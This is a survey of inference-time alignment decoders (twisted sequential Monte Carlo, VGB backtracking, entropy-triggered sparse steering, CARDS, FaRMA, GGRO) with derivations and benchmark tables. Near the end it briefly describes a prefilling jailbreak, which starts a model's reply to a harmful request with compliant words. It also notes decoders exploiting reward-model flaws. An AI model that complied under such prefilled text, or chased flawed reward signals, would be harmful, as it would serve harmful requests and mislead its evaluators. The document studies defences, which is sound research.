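Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, correct for such errors by writing K answers in parallel and repeatedly replacing weak ones with copies of strong ones. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is an older family of sampling methods, which engineers also use to track a robot's position. The aim here is to sample whole answers y from the target distribution

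σ(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/η) / Z,

which is the best policy under a KL penalty, with Z as its normalizing constant.

A "twist" function ψ estimates the future of each prefix. The ideal twist follows from adding up σ over all the answers that begin with s:

σ(s) = π0(s) · E[ exp(r/η) | the text so far is s, and π0 continues ] / Z.

For partial answers to follow the target at every length, ψ(s) must be proportional to the expectation in this formula. By the derivation behind Q#, that expectation equals exp(V_η(s)/η), where V_η is the soft value.

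Each step of the algorithm has three parts:

1. Each partial answer s draws a next token a from a proposal distribution q, such as the frozen model.
2. The extended answer gets the importance weight w = [ π0(a|s) / q(a|s) ] · [ ψ(s⊕a) / ψ(s) ].
3. The decoder draws K times, with replacement, from the extended answers in proportion to their weights. The draws become the new set.

At the last token, the actual exp(r/η) replaces ψ(s⊕a), and the decoder returns one answer, drawn in proportion to the final weights.

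When the frozen model is the proposal, the first factor is 1, so the weight is the exponential of the change in soft value divided by η. The table shows one step with three partial answers and η = 0.5.

| Partial answer | Soft value before the token | Soft value after it | Weight | Share of total weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.72 | 67% | 2.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 24% | 0.7 |
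| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 9% | 0.3 |

C disappears with 75% probability. The weight depends on the change in value because earlier rounds of resampling already accounted for the previous value. If C's value of 0.6 was an overestimate, this step removes the advantage C gained from it.

The correction works because the value estimates cancel in the product of the weights along a whole answer. Each estimate appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so only exp(r/η) remains. As K grows, the output therefore approaches the target even if the twist is poor, although a poor twist may require an impractically large K.

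The steering rule, q(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s)·ψ(s⊕a), is the proposal that makes the weights vary least for a single step. The weight then becomes Σ_a π0(a|s)·ψ(s⊕a) / ψ(s), which is 1 everywhere if the estimates are consistent. In the three-letter example, a partial answer ending in a gets a weight of 0.976 at the next step, and one ending in b gets 1.025. Their ratio, 1.05, exactly offsets the decoder's bias toward a.

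The random draws also matter, because keeping only the highest-valued prefixes, as blockwise selection does, can fail even when the values are exact. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which one opening always leads to a tiny reward, while another leads to a reward of 1 so rarely that its average reward is half that of the first. Beam search soon discards the second opening. Sampling in proportion to probability times reward picks it a third of the time, so the expected reward is at least 1/3.

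### Learning the twist

The ideal twist is an average over every possible continuation, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate it. Their method, contrastive twist learning, minimizes the KL divergence of the target's distribution over prefixes from the one that the current twist implies, at every prefix length. Each update raises the twist on prefixes of answers from the target and lowers it on prefixes that are likely under the current twist. This form of the divergence heavily penalizes low estimates for prefixes that lead to good answers, because resampling might otherwise eliminate those prefixes early.

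The method needs samples from the target, which are what the decoder is meant to produce. If the reward is a yes-or-no test, the researchers can draw answers from the frozen model until one passes. Otherwise, they run the sampler with the current twist and weight the finished answers by their true rewards.

Zhao and colleagues compare this with FUDGE and two other ways to train a twist. Soft Q-learning penalizes violations of the soft Bellman equation, and SIXO trains a classifier to tell prefixes of target answers from prefixes of ordinary answers. A twist can also be a handwritten rule. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests rewarding partial sentences that already contain words typical of the desired construction. Such a rule makes the weights less noisy without changing the target.

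### Measuring the distance from the target

Multiplying the average weights from every step gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average. The logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average, so it gives a lower bound on ln Z. For an upper bound, the researchers place one exact sample from the target among the K answers and keep it through every round.

The gap between the bounds on ln Z limits how far the sampler's output can be from the target. If the lower bound is −12.3 and the upper bound is −12.1, the KL divergences in the two directions add up to at most 0.2. An estimate of ln Z also lets us measure how far a fine-tuned model is from the same target.

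In one experiment, TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, had to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding such rare failures is useful in safety testing, but ordinary sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Sampling whole stories from the frozen model and reweighting them generally found no such stories. Resampling with learned twists eventually brought the two bounds together. With the steering rule as the proposal, the bounds met at a K orders of magnitude smaller, and resampling made no visible difference, apparently because a well-trained twist had left little error to correct.

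The next tests measured single steered answers without resampling. The table gives KL divergences for toxic stories by TinyStories and for one-star reviews by GPT-2 Medium. The last two rows are fine-tuned models. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) fine-tunes a model to minimize the divergence in the "target from method" columns, while PPO minimizes the divergence in the other columns.

| Method | Stories: method from target | Stories: target from method | Reviews: method from target | Reviews: target from method |
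|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

Contrastive twists did best on reviews and about as well as fine-tuning on stories. They did worse than DPG at writing 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token ending, with divergences of 23.9 and 8.9 against DPG's 13.3 and 4.9. Exact target samples were freely available for that task, and DPG can make full use of them. All of these models are very small by current standards, and the tests did not measure helpfulness.

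### How many partial answers it takes

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that with N partial answers of H tokens, and the frozen model as the proposal, the misplaced share of probability is at most

H · √( C · (1 + D) / N ).

C is the largest factor by which exact steering would raise any token's probability. D measures the error in the value estimates and is zero if they are exact. For 100 tokens, C = 2 and exact value estimates, guaranteeing a share of 10% takes two million partial answers.

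Standard SMC probably needs far fewer partial answers in practice, but the number still has to grow with length. Even with exact values, it needs a number at least proportional to the square root of H, while the steering rule needs only one answer. Golowich and colleagues attribute this to resampling, which makes whether each partial answer survives depend on the others. Their modified version accepts or rejects each extension separately, and with exact values it also needs only one.

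Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, study the error in a single step, where the estimate for a prefix can differ by a factor of 1+ε from the average estimate for its extensions. In the worst case, the computation that any sampler needs over T steps grows at least in proportion to (1+ε)^(2T/3). At ε = 0.05, this factor is about 26 for 100 steps and more than 10^14 for 1,000. To keep the computation manageable, the error per step, ε, has to shrink in proportion to 1/T.

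### Backtracking: a random walk that can delete tokens

Instead of running many answers in parallel, a decoder can revise a single one. The algorithm in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, called VGB, treats decoding as a random walk on the tree of all possible prefixes. V̂(s) is an estimate of E[exp(r/η)], the same quantity as the ideal twist. For a yes-or-no reward, it can simply be the chance of success. At each step the walk stays where it is with a probability of one half. Otherwise it chooses among these moves:

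- deleting the last token, with weight V̂(s);
- adding token a, with weight π0(a|s) · V̂(s⊕a).

Suppose that two next tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and estimated chances of success of 0.2 and 0.8. The weights for adding them are 0.14 and 0.24, which sum to 0.38. If V̂(s) is also 0.38, the estimates are consistent, and the next move is equally likely to add a token or delete one. If V̂(s) is 0.76, the estimate for the prefix is twice what its continuations imply, and the chance of deletion rises to two thirds.

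Backtracking also helps when a mistake lowers the value estimate one token late. When the mistake is made, every candidate for the next token has the same estimate, so ordinary steering can't use the estimates to avoid it. VGB can delete the bad token once the estimate drops.

With these weights, the walk is as likely in the long run to cross a given link in the tree in one direction as in the other. It therefore visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of the links there. A finished answer has only one link, with weight π0(y)·exp(r(y)/η), which is the answer's weight in the target distribution. Errors in the value estimate at earlier prefixes can slow the walk, but they don't change the relative frequencies of finished answers.

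The main guarantee assumes that the final reward is exact and that every estimate is within a factor of 1+ε of the true value. The number of steps the walk needs to get close to the target is then roughly proportional to H²·(1+ε)^4. The walk may stop at an unfinished answer and so need on the order of H restarts, but a small change to the algorithm removes this extra factor of H.

This result is compatible with the exponential lower bound that Zhu and Lu prove, because the two results define error differently. If the estimates can be off by 5% at each of 100 steps, the estimate for an early prefix can be off by a factor of 131, which makes the term (1+ε)^4 about 300 million.

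VGB has a weaker guarantee that requires the value estimates to be accurate only on average over the target's prefixes and does not need the exact reward. Under this guarantee, VGB rarely misses the target's typical answers altogether, but it may make them much less likely. For 100 tokens and nearly exact values, the guarantee covers 90% of the target's probability, but allows those answers to be up to 48,000 times less likely than they should be. SMC has a stronger guarantee under the same condition, because the bound by Golowich and colleagues limits the total misplaced probability.

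### Tests of backtracking

With trained value networks, VGB stayed closer to the target than ordinary steering in the three-letter example, and its advantage grew with length. VGB also found correct answers in less time in a task designed so that the network could evaluate some tokens only later.

Another test used a small language model trained on balanced sequences of square and round brackets, in which round brackets were uncommon. The model had to complete a prefix of only round brackets. The researchers compared VGB with many settings of blockwise selection and blockwise rejection sampling, allowing each a similar number of model calls. No setting beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

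The gains were smaller when Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB's error in the distribution of test lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for ordinary steering, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal in the types of data used and in the share of distinct tests (37.4% and 37.0%).

The same model was also used to write sentences without the letter e. The usual method blocks any token that contains one, which can leave a phrase with no natural ending. VGB estimated value with a simple formula instead of a trained network, and its sentences scored higher for coherence than the usual method's over a wide range of settings when rated with GPT-4o-mini. In all these tests, the walk stopped at the first finished answer to save time, but the guarantee doesn't cover this shortcut.

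Later work extends the idea. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a broader class of random processes that can return to earlier states. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts VGB to language models that start from fully masked text and gradually reveal tokens, so backtracking means masking a token again. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies VGB to image generation and robot planning, and finds that search improves when the value estimate also guides backward moves.

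### Parallel samples and lost variety

Running K partial answers takes about K times as much computation as running one, plus the computation for scoring them at every step. Using the steering rule as the proposal adds to this because each token requires a pass through both the language model and the twist network, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out. But the partial answers can run in parallel, so the user may not wait much longer. For 100 tokens, SMC needs about 100 rounds, while VGB's guarantee requires on the order of 10,000 steps, which must run one after another.

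Resampling also reduces variety. In the example with A, B and C, there is a 31% chance that all three survivors are copies of the same partial answer. Even with 32 partial answers of equal weight, each round eliminates about 36% of them by chance, and after roughly 60 rounds all the survivors share the same opening.

Unreliable early scores make this worse. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that reward models for reasoning steps are often overconfident early in a solution, so a few partial answers quickly take nearly all the weight. A common safeguard is to resample only when the effective sample size falls too low. For weights that add up to one, this size is 1/Σw², which is about 2 out of 3 in the example. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) instead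 adjusts the weights before the partial answers lose their variety.

Despite these losses, SMC did well in mathematics. Golowich and colleagues ran it 100 times on each of the 500 competition problems in Math500, using a Qwen2.5 model with about 1 billion parameters and a value model with 7 billion. With 32 partial solutions, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. Results on the harder AIME contest were similar.

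When the researchers varied the value model's confidence on ten of the problems, settings with larger measured errors often gave higher accuracy, so better value estimates did not explain the gain. They suspect that overconfident values remove wrong solutions more effectively but also remove some correct ones. That is worthwhile in mathematics, where one correct solution is enough, but not for a decoder meant to preserve the frozen model's full range of good answers.

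## Sparse Junction Steering: guiding only some tokens to cut the cost

Steering adds computation for each token it guides, and the amount varies greatly between methods. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* reduces the total by steering only where the frozen model is uncertain about the next token. Other methods score whole phrases instead of single tokens, or score the entire vocabulary in one pass.

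### What steering adds to each token

A decoder with a value network must score k candidate texts at every step. Han and colleagues write m for the computation that the language model needs to process one token and n for the computation that the second network needs. For an answer of T tokens, they give these costs:

- T²·m for a fine-tuned model;
- T²·(m + k·n) for their own method, VAS;
- N·T²·(m + n) for best-of-N.

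If both networks are the same size, VAS with k = 20 takes 21 times as much compute as the language model alone, and best-of-128 takes 256 times as much. With a 1-billion-parameter network steering a 7-billion-parameter model, VAS takes about 3.9 times as much. The factor T² applies when each network reprocesses the whole text at every step. If both store their earlier results, T² becomes T and the ratios stay the same.

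Rashid and colleagues made a similar estimate for PARGS, their reward model for partial answers, with k = 10. Steering adds 4.3 times the computation of GPT-2 Large but only 0.47 times that of Llama-2-7B, because both use the same small reward model. Best-of-10 adds nine times the language model's computation in either case. However, they counted only one new token per candidate for the reward model. That model, DeBERTa, reads text in both directions, so a new token changes its representation of every earlier one, and it must process the whole text again. For a text of 100 tokens, steering would add about 47 times the computation of Llama-2-7B, well above best-of-10.

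The table compares the methods for an answer of exactly 128 tokens, with ten candidates, samples or partial answers where a method needs them.

| Method | Tokens the language model generates | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen or fine-tuned model alone | 128 | None |
| Reward model that scores the whole vocabulary | 128 | 128 passes |
| Log-ratio of a small tuned and untuned model | 128 | 128 passes through each |
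| Value network | 128 | 1,280 candidates |
| Best-of-10 | 1,280 | 10 complete answers |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 1,280 | 1,280 partial answers |
| One rollout per candidate, as in Transfer Q* | about 81,400 | 1,280 complete answers |

The rollouts take so many tokens because each candidate needs a continuation to the end of the answer. At the first step, each of the ten candidates needs 127 more tokens. At the second, each needs 126, and so on. The total is 10 · (127 + 126 + … + 0) = 81,280 extra tokens, enough to write 635 complete answers for best-of-N.

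Caching greatly reduces the number of tokens the value network has to process. Without it, the network rereads the answer so far for each of the 1,280 candidates, which totals 82,560 tokens, and rereading a 200-token prompt each time adds another 256,000. A left-to-right network that stores its earlier results processes the prompt once and one new token per candidate, or 1,480 tokens in all. Caching can't reduce the 81,280 rollout tokens, because they are all new text. Deng and Raffel also note that storing and copying the earlier results takes GPU memory and slows decoding.

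Running times depend heavily on hardware and code, so they are most useful for comparing methods within one paper. For example, ARGS took 7.7 seconds for a 128-token answer in GenARM's tests, but *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt.

### Steering where the model is uncertain

Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), the method in the Sparse Junction Steering paper, measures uncertainty by the entropy of the frozen model's next-token probabilities:

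−Σ_a π0(a|s) · ln π0(a|s).

For example, probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.15, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.28. Entropy takes almost no extra computation because the frozen model has already produced the probabilities. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, a value model scores the ten most likely tokens and the decoder applies the steering rule. Otherwise the decoder samples from the frozen model. A threshold of about 1.0 worked best across models and tasks.

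The steering rule suggests why most tokens can be left alone. Suppose η = 1 and one token has a value one point higher than each of the others. If the frozen model gives that token a probability of 3%, steering raises it to 8% and the expected reward by 0.05. If the frozen model gives it 30%, steering raises it to 54% and the expected reward by 0.24. The second gain is about five times larger for the same computation. Steering a confident model can also do harm, because an error in the value estimate may push it away from the right token.

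This approach is weak when the model is confidently wrong. If the model assigns 97% probability to a token that begins a harmful answer, SIA does not use the value model at that token. The paper acknowledges that some low-entropy tokens strongly affect what comes later in the answer.

The researchers compared entropy with several other ways to choose which tokens to steer, using Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Choosing at random did poorly. Steering only the first tokens worked fairly well for harmful requests, where most of the uncertain tokens come early. It worked less well for ordinary instructions, where the uncertain tokens are spread more evenly. A rule based on how far back the model's attention reaches gave inconsistent results.

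*Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh* (2026) provides separate evidence that uncertain tokens matter more. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered difficult science questions while attending to only part of the earlier text at selected steps. Restricting attention at high-entropy steps made the answers much longer, while restricting it at a similar number of random steps had little effect. The experiment used one random seed and measured length and accuracy, not alignment.

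Choosing tokens at random can work for other kinds of steering. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal activations at randomly chosen tokens and kept most of the effect of changing them at every token. This may be because their method pushes toward the same behavior wherever they apply it, while the steering rule has an effect only where plausible candidate tokens have different values.

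### A value model trained on averages

SIA also changes how the value model learns. CD-FUDGE trains the prediction for every prefix to match the final reward. SIA requires only that the average prediction over an answer match it, with the loss

( (1/T) · Σ_t V_θ(s_t) − r )².

The paper argues that the reward of one answer is a poor target for each of its prefixes, but Mudgal and colleagues had already shown that the noise in these targets averages out over many answers. The new loss also has a problem similar to the one Rashid and colleagues found in ordinary reward models. It lets unfinished prefixes have any values, provided that the last prediction makes up the difference. For a three-token answer with a reward of 1, predictions of 1, 1 and 1 fit perfectly, and so do 0, 0 and 3.

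The new loss still worked better in practice. Steering every token of Qwen3-1.7B raised the average reward on ordinary instructions from 1.81 to 5.53 with the new loss, compared with 3.13 with the older one. When the researchers inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple" halfway through answers, predictions at the phrase fell 4.8 standard deviations below those for the rest of the answer with the new loss, compared with 1.3 with the older one.

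A correct value should stay low after the nonsense, because the finished answer will still contain it. The test therefore suggests that the network learned to score the quality of the most recent words more than the expected final reward. Such a score can still help a decoder choose the next token, but it may miss words that cause problems only later.

### Quality and cost of sparse steering

In nearly all tests, SIA did best when it steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. The table gives average scores from a reward model that was not used for steering. That model belongs to the same Skywork series as the reward model used to train the value models, so the two may share some errors.

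| Model and prompts | Unsteered | Every token steered | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary instructions | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary instructions | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary instructions | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 |

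SIA clearly beat full steering on ordinary instructions with the two Qwen models and did slightly worse in the other four cases. GPT-4o scored 100 answers per test and rated SIA higher in four of the six. Sparse steering therefore loses little quality and sometimes improves it.

Steering only some tokens also let the researchers use higher strengths successfully. When they steered every token, raising the strength sometimes made answers to ordinary instructions much worse. Eshraghi and colleagues likewise found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls.

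The savings depend on the share of tokens steered. With ten candidates and a value model as large as the language model, steering every token takes one pass to generate each token and ten to score the candidates, or 11 in total. Steering 20% of tokens takes an average of 3.8 passes per token, with one to generate the token, two to score candidates, and 0.8 for the value model to read unsteered tokens. Steering 80% takes 9.2, which saves little.

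Steering about 20% of tokens was enough to match best-of-8 in most tests. Best-of-8 takes 16 passes per token if a model of the same size scores the answers, so SIA needed about a quarter of the computation. A smaller value model would reduce the computation further. Value models with 3 or 4 billion parameters steered models with 8 to 14 billion, often by intervening on an even smaller share of tokens.

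These figures are operation counts. The researchers did not time SIA against steering every token, but they timed best-of-N with and without SIA, adjusting N so that both reached the same quality.

| Model | Best-of-N alone | Best-of-N with SIA | Memory alone | Memory with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.5 s | 10.7 s | 4.2 GB | 8.9 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4 s | 9.1 s | 8.6 GB | 19.7 GB |
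| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.5 s | 2.7 s | 7.0 GB | 14.6 GB |

Each steered answer takes longer to generate, but best-of-N needs far fewer steered answers than unsteered ones. Memory use roughly doubles because the GPU must also hold the value model. The speedup was largest for Llama-3.2-3B, whose unsteered answers scored worst, so best-of-N alone probably needed many samples to find a good one.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* also intervenes at only a few positions, where it inserts extra tokens chosen with the reward model's gradients.

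### Cascade Reward Sampling: accepting or rejecting segments

In Cascade Reward Sampling (CARDS), the segment-based method of Li and colleagues, a segment ends where the frozen model's entropy reaches a threshold, or after 32 tokens. An ordinary reward model then scores the answer up to that point, and the decoder accepts the segment with probability

min( 1, exp( (r − τ)/β ) ),

where r is the score, τ is the target for that length and β controls how strict the test is. At β = 0.5, a segment that meets the target always passes, while one that leaves the answer a point below it passes 14% of the time. After a rejection, the frozen model writes a new segment from the same place. The target rises as the answer grows, because longer partial answers tend to score higher, and it starts fairly high because early segments have the most influence on the rest.

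The table gives the computation needed per 128-token answer with LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF. The reward model that steered the text also produced the reward scores, so the GPT-4 ratings out of ten are better evidence of quality.

| Method | Tokens generated | Reward-model calls | Minutes per 100 answers | Reward | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 | 7.65 | 5.80 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 239 | 7.85 | 5.82 |
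| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96 | 7.89 | 6.05 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 | 8.30 | 6.28 |

CARDS generated about 6.5 tokens for each one it kept, in segments of about 21 tokens. It took a third as long as best-of-20 because it discards a weak segment rather than a whole answer. The comparison with ARGS is less fair because 5,120 calls imply 40 candidates per token, four times as many as in the original ARGS experiments. With ten candidates, ARGS would make 1,408 model calls in total, still more than the 873 for CARDS.

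On Mistral-7B, CARDS was even faster, taking 48 minutes, and its reward was 12.49, compared with 8.85 for ARGS. GPT-4 rated the two almost equally, at 7.65 for CARDS and 7.57 for ARGS, so much of the extra reward may have come from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

The time per answer is also unpredictable, because difficult prompts and higher targets can lead to more rejections. Batching, or processing many users' requests together, is hard because segments end at different points in different answers. Li and colleagues name this as an open problem.

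### Scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass

In 2025, Rashid and colleagues built a reward model called FaRMA that reads the current text once and outputs a score for every possible next token. Each decoding step then takes one pass through the language model and one through the reward model, no matter how many candidates there are.

The design also makes it practical to train each prefix's score to match the score of its best completion, because one pass finds the highest-scoring next token. An ordinary reward model would need a separate pass for every token in the vocabulary. FaRMA alternates this training with the usual loss on pairs of complete answers.

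Rashid and colleagues tested FaRMA with Llama-3.2-1B on summaries of Reddit posts and with Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF dialogue. A separate reward model scored the results. Each time is for a whole test of 100 summaries or 50 replies.

| Method | Model calls per summary | Summary reward | Summary minutes | Dialogue reward | Dialogue minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | – | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
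| Controlled Decoding | 663 | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| ARGS | 657 | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 642 | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| CARDS | 338 | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 107 | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| DPO | – | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |

FaRMA was five to six times faster than the three methods that score candidates separately, and three to four times faster than CARDS. Its rewards were close to DPO's. The standard errors range from 0.12 to 0.19, so its lead over CARDS on summaries and its deficit on dialogue are both inconclusive. A FaRMA model half the size cut the dialogue time to 3 minutes but lowered the reward to 1.41.

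CARDS produced very similar answers across repeated runs of the same prompt. On a measure of overlap where 1 means identical, ten of its dialogue replies averaged 0.86, compared with 0.24 for FaRMA and 0.29 for the frozen model. Li and colleagues had reported good diversity for CARDS on Mistral, but they measured repetition within single answers. Rashid and colleagues set the CARDS target to DPO's average reward, and a higher target could have raised its scores but made it slower.

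FaRMA's success is somewhat surprising, because Han and colleagues and Q# both reported worse results when one network scored the whole vocabulary. GenARM also scores every token in one pass and does well. FaRMA and GenARM both train on preference pairs instead of sampled rewards, which may make the scores easier to learn, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

### Reusing guidance in diffusion language models

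A decoder can also steer a diffusion language model, which gradually reveals the tokens of a masked answer. The decoder fills in the masked positions provisionally, scores the result, and uses the reward model's gradient to adjust the token probabilities. Repeating this for every token is slow. In *FastGuide*, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) tested this guidance on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, taking the best of four answers with and without it. Guidance raised the reward by 0.6 to 1.0 points but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long.

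FastGuide computes one reward gradient for each group of up to eight tokens. It still updates the language model's predictions after each token, because tokens chosen independently often conflict. If the model is no longer confident about a token after the update, the decoder leaves it for a later step.

With this caching, guided decoding took 0.9 to 1.3 times as long as ordinary best-of-4 and kept a gain of 0.1 to 0.65 points. The reward model that guided the text also measured these gains. The differences were smaller with a separate judge. On one benchmark, it rated ordinary best-of-4 at 3.97 out of 5, full guidance at 4.05 and FastGuide at 4.02.

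## How the methods compare in alignment quality

Papers on guided decoding often disagree about which method works best, partly because they measure quality in different ways. The usual measures are average reward, reward gained per unit of KL divergence, preference judgments and diversity, and each can make a worse method look better.

### What each measure can miss

Average reward takes little compute to calculate, but it includes the reward model's mistakes. The problem is worst when the same model guides decoding and grades the results, because the decoder favors text that this model scores highly, including text that it scores too highly. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* distinguishes a "picker" model, which selects among sampled answers, from an "oracle" model, which grades the results. Separating the two helps less if both were trained on the same preference data, because they may then share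 mistakes.

Reward per unit of KL divergence relates a method's gain to how much it changes the frozen model, but the divergence doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Suppose the frozen model opens 5% of its answers with a certain greeting. A decoder that opens every answer with that greeting and changes nothing else has a divergence of ln 20 ≈ 3.0. That is about the same as the upper bound for best-of-50, which can change the whole answer.

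Preference judgments compare answers directly, but judges have biases too, commonly about length. GenARM's lead over best-of-16 in comparisons with GPT-4 reversed after a correction for length. A judge may also fail to separate qualities that researchers want to measure separately. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness across methods and settings, compared with 0.13 for two models trained to score these qualities separately. Combined win-or-tie rates can also mislead because they count each tie for both methods. If two methods each win 40 of 100 comparisons against each other and tie the other 20, both can report 60%.

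Diversity can mean variety among several answers to one prompt or a lack of repetition within one answer. Rashid and colleagues measured the first kind by generating ten answers to each of 50 prompts and calculating their overlap, so a lower score means more varied answers. PARGS averaged 0.203, DPO 0.206 and ordinary sampling 0.230. Random words would score well on either kind, so these figures mean little without a measure of quality.

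### The 2024 tests of PARGS

Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS, their reward model for partial answers, with several decoders and fine-tuned models under the same setup. The table shows average rewards over 100 answers, with standard errors. GPT-2 Large summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and Zephyr-7B followed instructions from UltraFeedback.

| Method | TL;DR summaries | UltraFeedback instructions |
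|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 ± 0.20 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS | 2.36 ± 0.20 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.81 ± 0.26 | −0.57 ± 0.09 |
| PPO | 2.41 ± 0.23 | – |

PARGS, PPO and best-of-10 had similar scores on summaries. On UltraFeedback, best-of-10 improved on the frozen model by 1.33 points and PARGS by only 0.39. Best-of-10 also led clearly in dialogue with Llama-2-7B, where it scored 0.17, compared with −0.79 for DPO and −0.88 for PARGS. The other decoders that generate a single answer scored between −1.42 and −0.97.

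The grader was a whole-answer reward model, separate from the one trained for PARGS. ARGS and best-of-10 also rely on whole-answer reward models, so its scores may be biased toward them. But best-of-10 also beat PARGS on two of the three tasks when GPT-4 was the judge. The next table shows how often PARGS won and lost against each opponent. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Summaries: won / lost | Dialogue: won / lost | Instructions: won / lost |
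|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding | 75% / 25% | 52% / 40% | 53% / 34% |
| ARGS | 73% / 27% | 49% / 40% | 42% / 35% |
| Best-of-10 | 55% / 45% | 36% / 53% | 29% / 52% |
| DPO | 59% / 40% | 27% / 59% | 65% / 28% |
| PPO | 56% / 44% | – | – |

DPO and PARGS had nearly the same average reward in dialogue, but GPT-4 preferred DPO by more than two to one. DPO also did better on a signed-rank test, which compares the two methods' rewards prompt by prompt. A few very low scores may have pulled down DPO's average, which had an unusually large standard error. PARGS was not significantly better than ARGS or Controlled Decoding in dialogue on the signed-rank test. On UltraFeedback, DPO scored below the frozen model, so it was a weak baseline there.

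In a small human evaluation, six people rated UltraFeedback answers without knowing which method had produced them, with 20 comparisons between PARGS and each competing method. PARGS won 9, tied 10 and lost 1 against ARGS, and won 12, tied 5 and lost 3 against DPO. Against Controlled Decoding, it won 10, tied 4 and lost 6, a margin that chance could easily produce. The raters did not compare PARGS with best-of-10, its strongest competitor on this dataset.

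### Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization

Best-of-N can select only from answers that the frozen model happens to write. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (GGRO), from June 2026, uses the reward model to suggest words as well as score them. The gradient of the reward estimates how the score would change if a different token stood at a given position, and one calculation covers the whole vocabulary. The decoder works as follows:

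1. The frozen model writes until the entropy of its next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold.
2. The decoder inserts the token that the gradient rates most likely to raise the reward.
3. The frozen model continues from that token to the next uncertain position.
4. The decoder repeats steps 2 and 3 several times and keeps the segment with the highest reward.

(The published formula has a minus sign that would select the token most likely to lower the reward. This is presumably a misprint, because the method raised rewards.)

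The researchers paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a weaker 3-billion-parameter one. They tested safety by measuring how often a prefilling attack succeeded. This attack begins the model's reply to a harmful request with compliant words. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate helpfulness out of ten and MMLU-Pro to measure accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions.

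| Method | Attack success, 8B | Helpfulness, 8B | MMLU-Pro, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Helpfulness, 3B | MMLU-Pro, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 54.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% | 67.8% | 7.66 | 39.5% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 8.12 | 51.4% | 64.8% | 8.09 | 37.3% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 34.9% | 8.39 | 51.2% | 63.5% | 7.91 | 41.0% |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 8.41 | 50.3% | 60.5% | 7.71 | 40.1% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 52.5% | 65.9% | 8.11 | 44.2% |
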